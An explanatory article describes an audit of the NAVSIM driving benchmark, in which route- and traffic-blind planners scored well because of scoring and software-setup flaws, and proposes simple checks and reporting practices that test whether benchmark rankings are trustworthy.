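The filter changed a failure to a pass in only about 2 per cent of Ignore-All's collision checks, compared with more than 99.9 per cent of its drivable-area checks. But a simulated car that drives far off the road often misses the traffic it would otherwise have hit, so the collision check couldn't correct the ranking.

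Changing the weight on progress would not have fixed the problem. The auditors looked at 574 scenes in which the car was closing on a nearby vehicle ahead, and no weighting of the component scores put PDM-Closed more than 0.17 points ahead of Ignore-All.

The audit doesn't show that published NAVSIM rankings are wrong. It covers one software setup on one type of computer, and papers rarely list the numerical libraries used. When the auditors rescored one published result with different library versions, they got 41.74, almost exactly the reported 41.7. The faulty setup gave zero, so the published score evidently came from a working installation. The auditors also didn't compare blind planners under the full two-stage score.

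### Testing a benchmark with blind planners

Wei, Yu and colleagues propose testing a benchmark with two planners before trusting its rankings: one that ignores both the route and the traffic, and one that follows the route but ignores the traffic. If either outranks good planners that can see other road users, the benchmark's score isn't evidence that a planner responds well to traffic.

A high score for a blind planner does not identify the cause, so the audit adds four checks:

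- Confirm that the scorer itself receives the positions of the other road users and that its collision result changes when a plan avoids them.
- Count how often the human filter changes a failure to a pass on each component.
- Check that the simulated car stays near its plan and that its speeds are physically possible.
- Score the same plans with a different solver or software version, and see whether the blind planners fall to the bottom.

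They also recommend that researchers report their software versions and numerical libraries. They don't recommend simply removing the human filter, because without it the benchmark can give human drivers and PDM-Closed a score of zero in busy scenes for justified violations.

These tests are easy to run, and a benchmark that fails them clearly needs repair. Passing them is a low bar, because a planner that is not blind can still see an oncoming car and turn in front of it. A benchmark could also test whether it rewards risky progress by running two versions of PDM-Closed that see the same traffic, one of which accepts much smaller gaps. If that version scored higher because it covered more distance, the benchmark would be rewarding risk.
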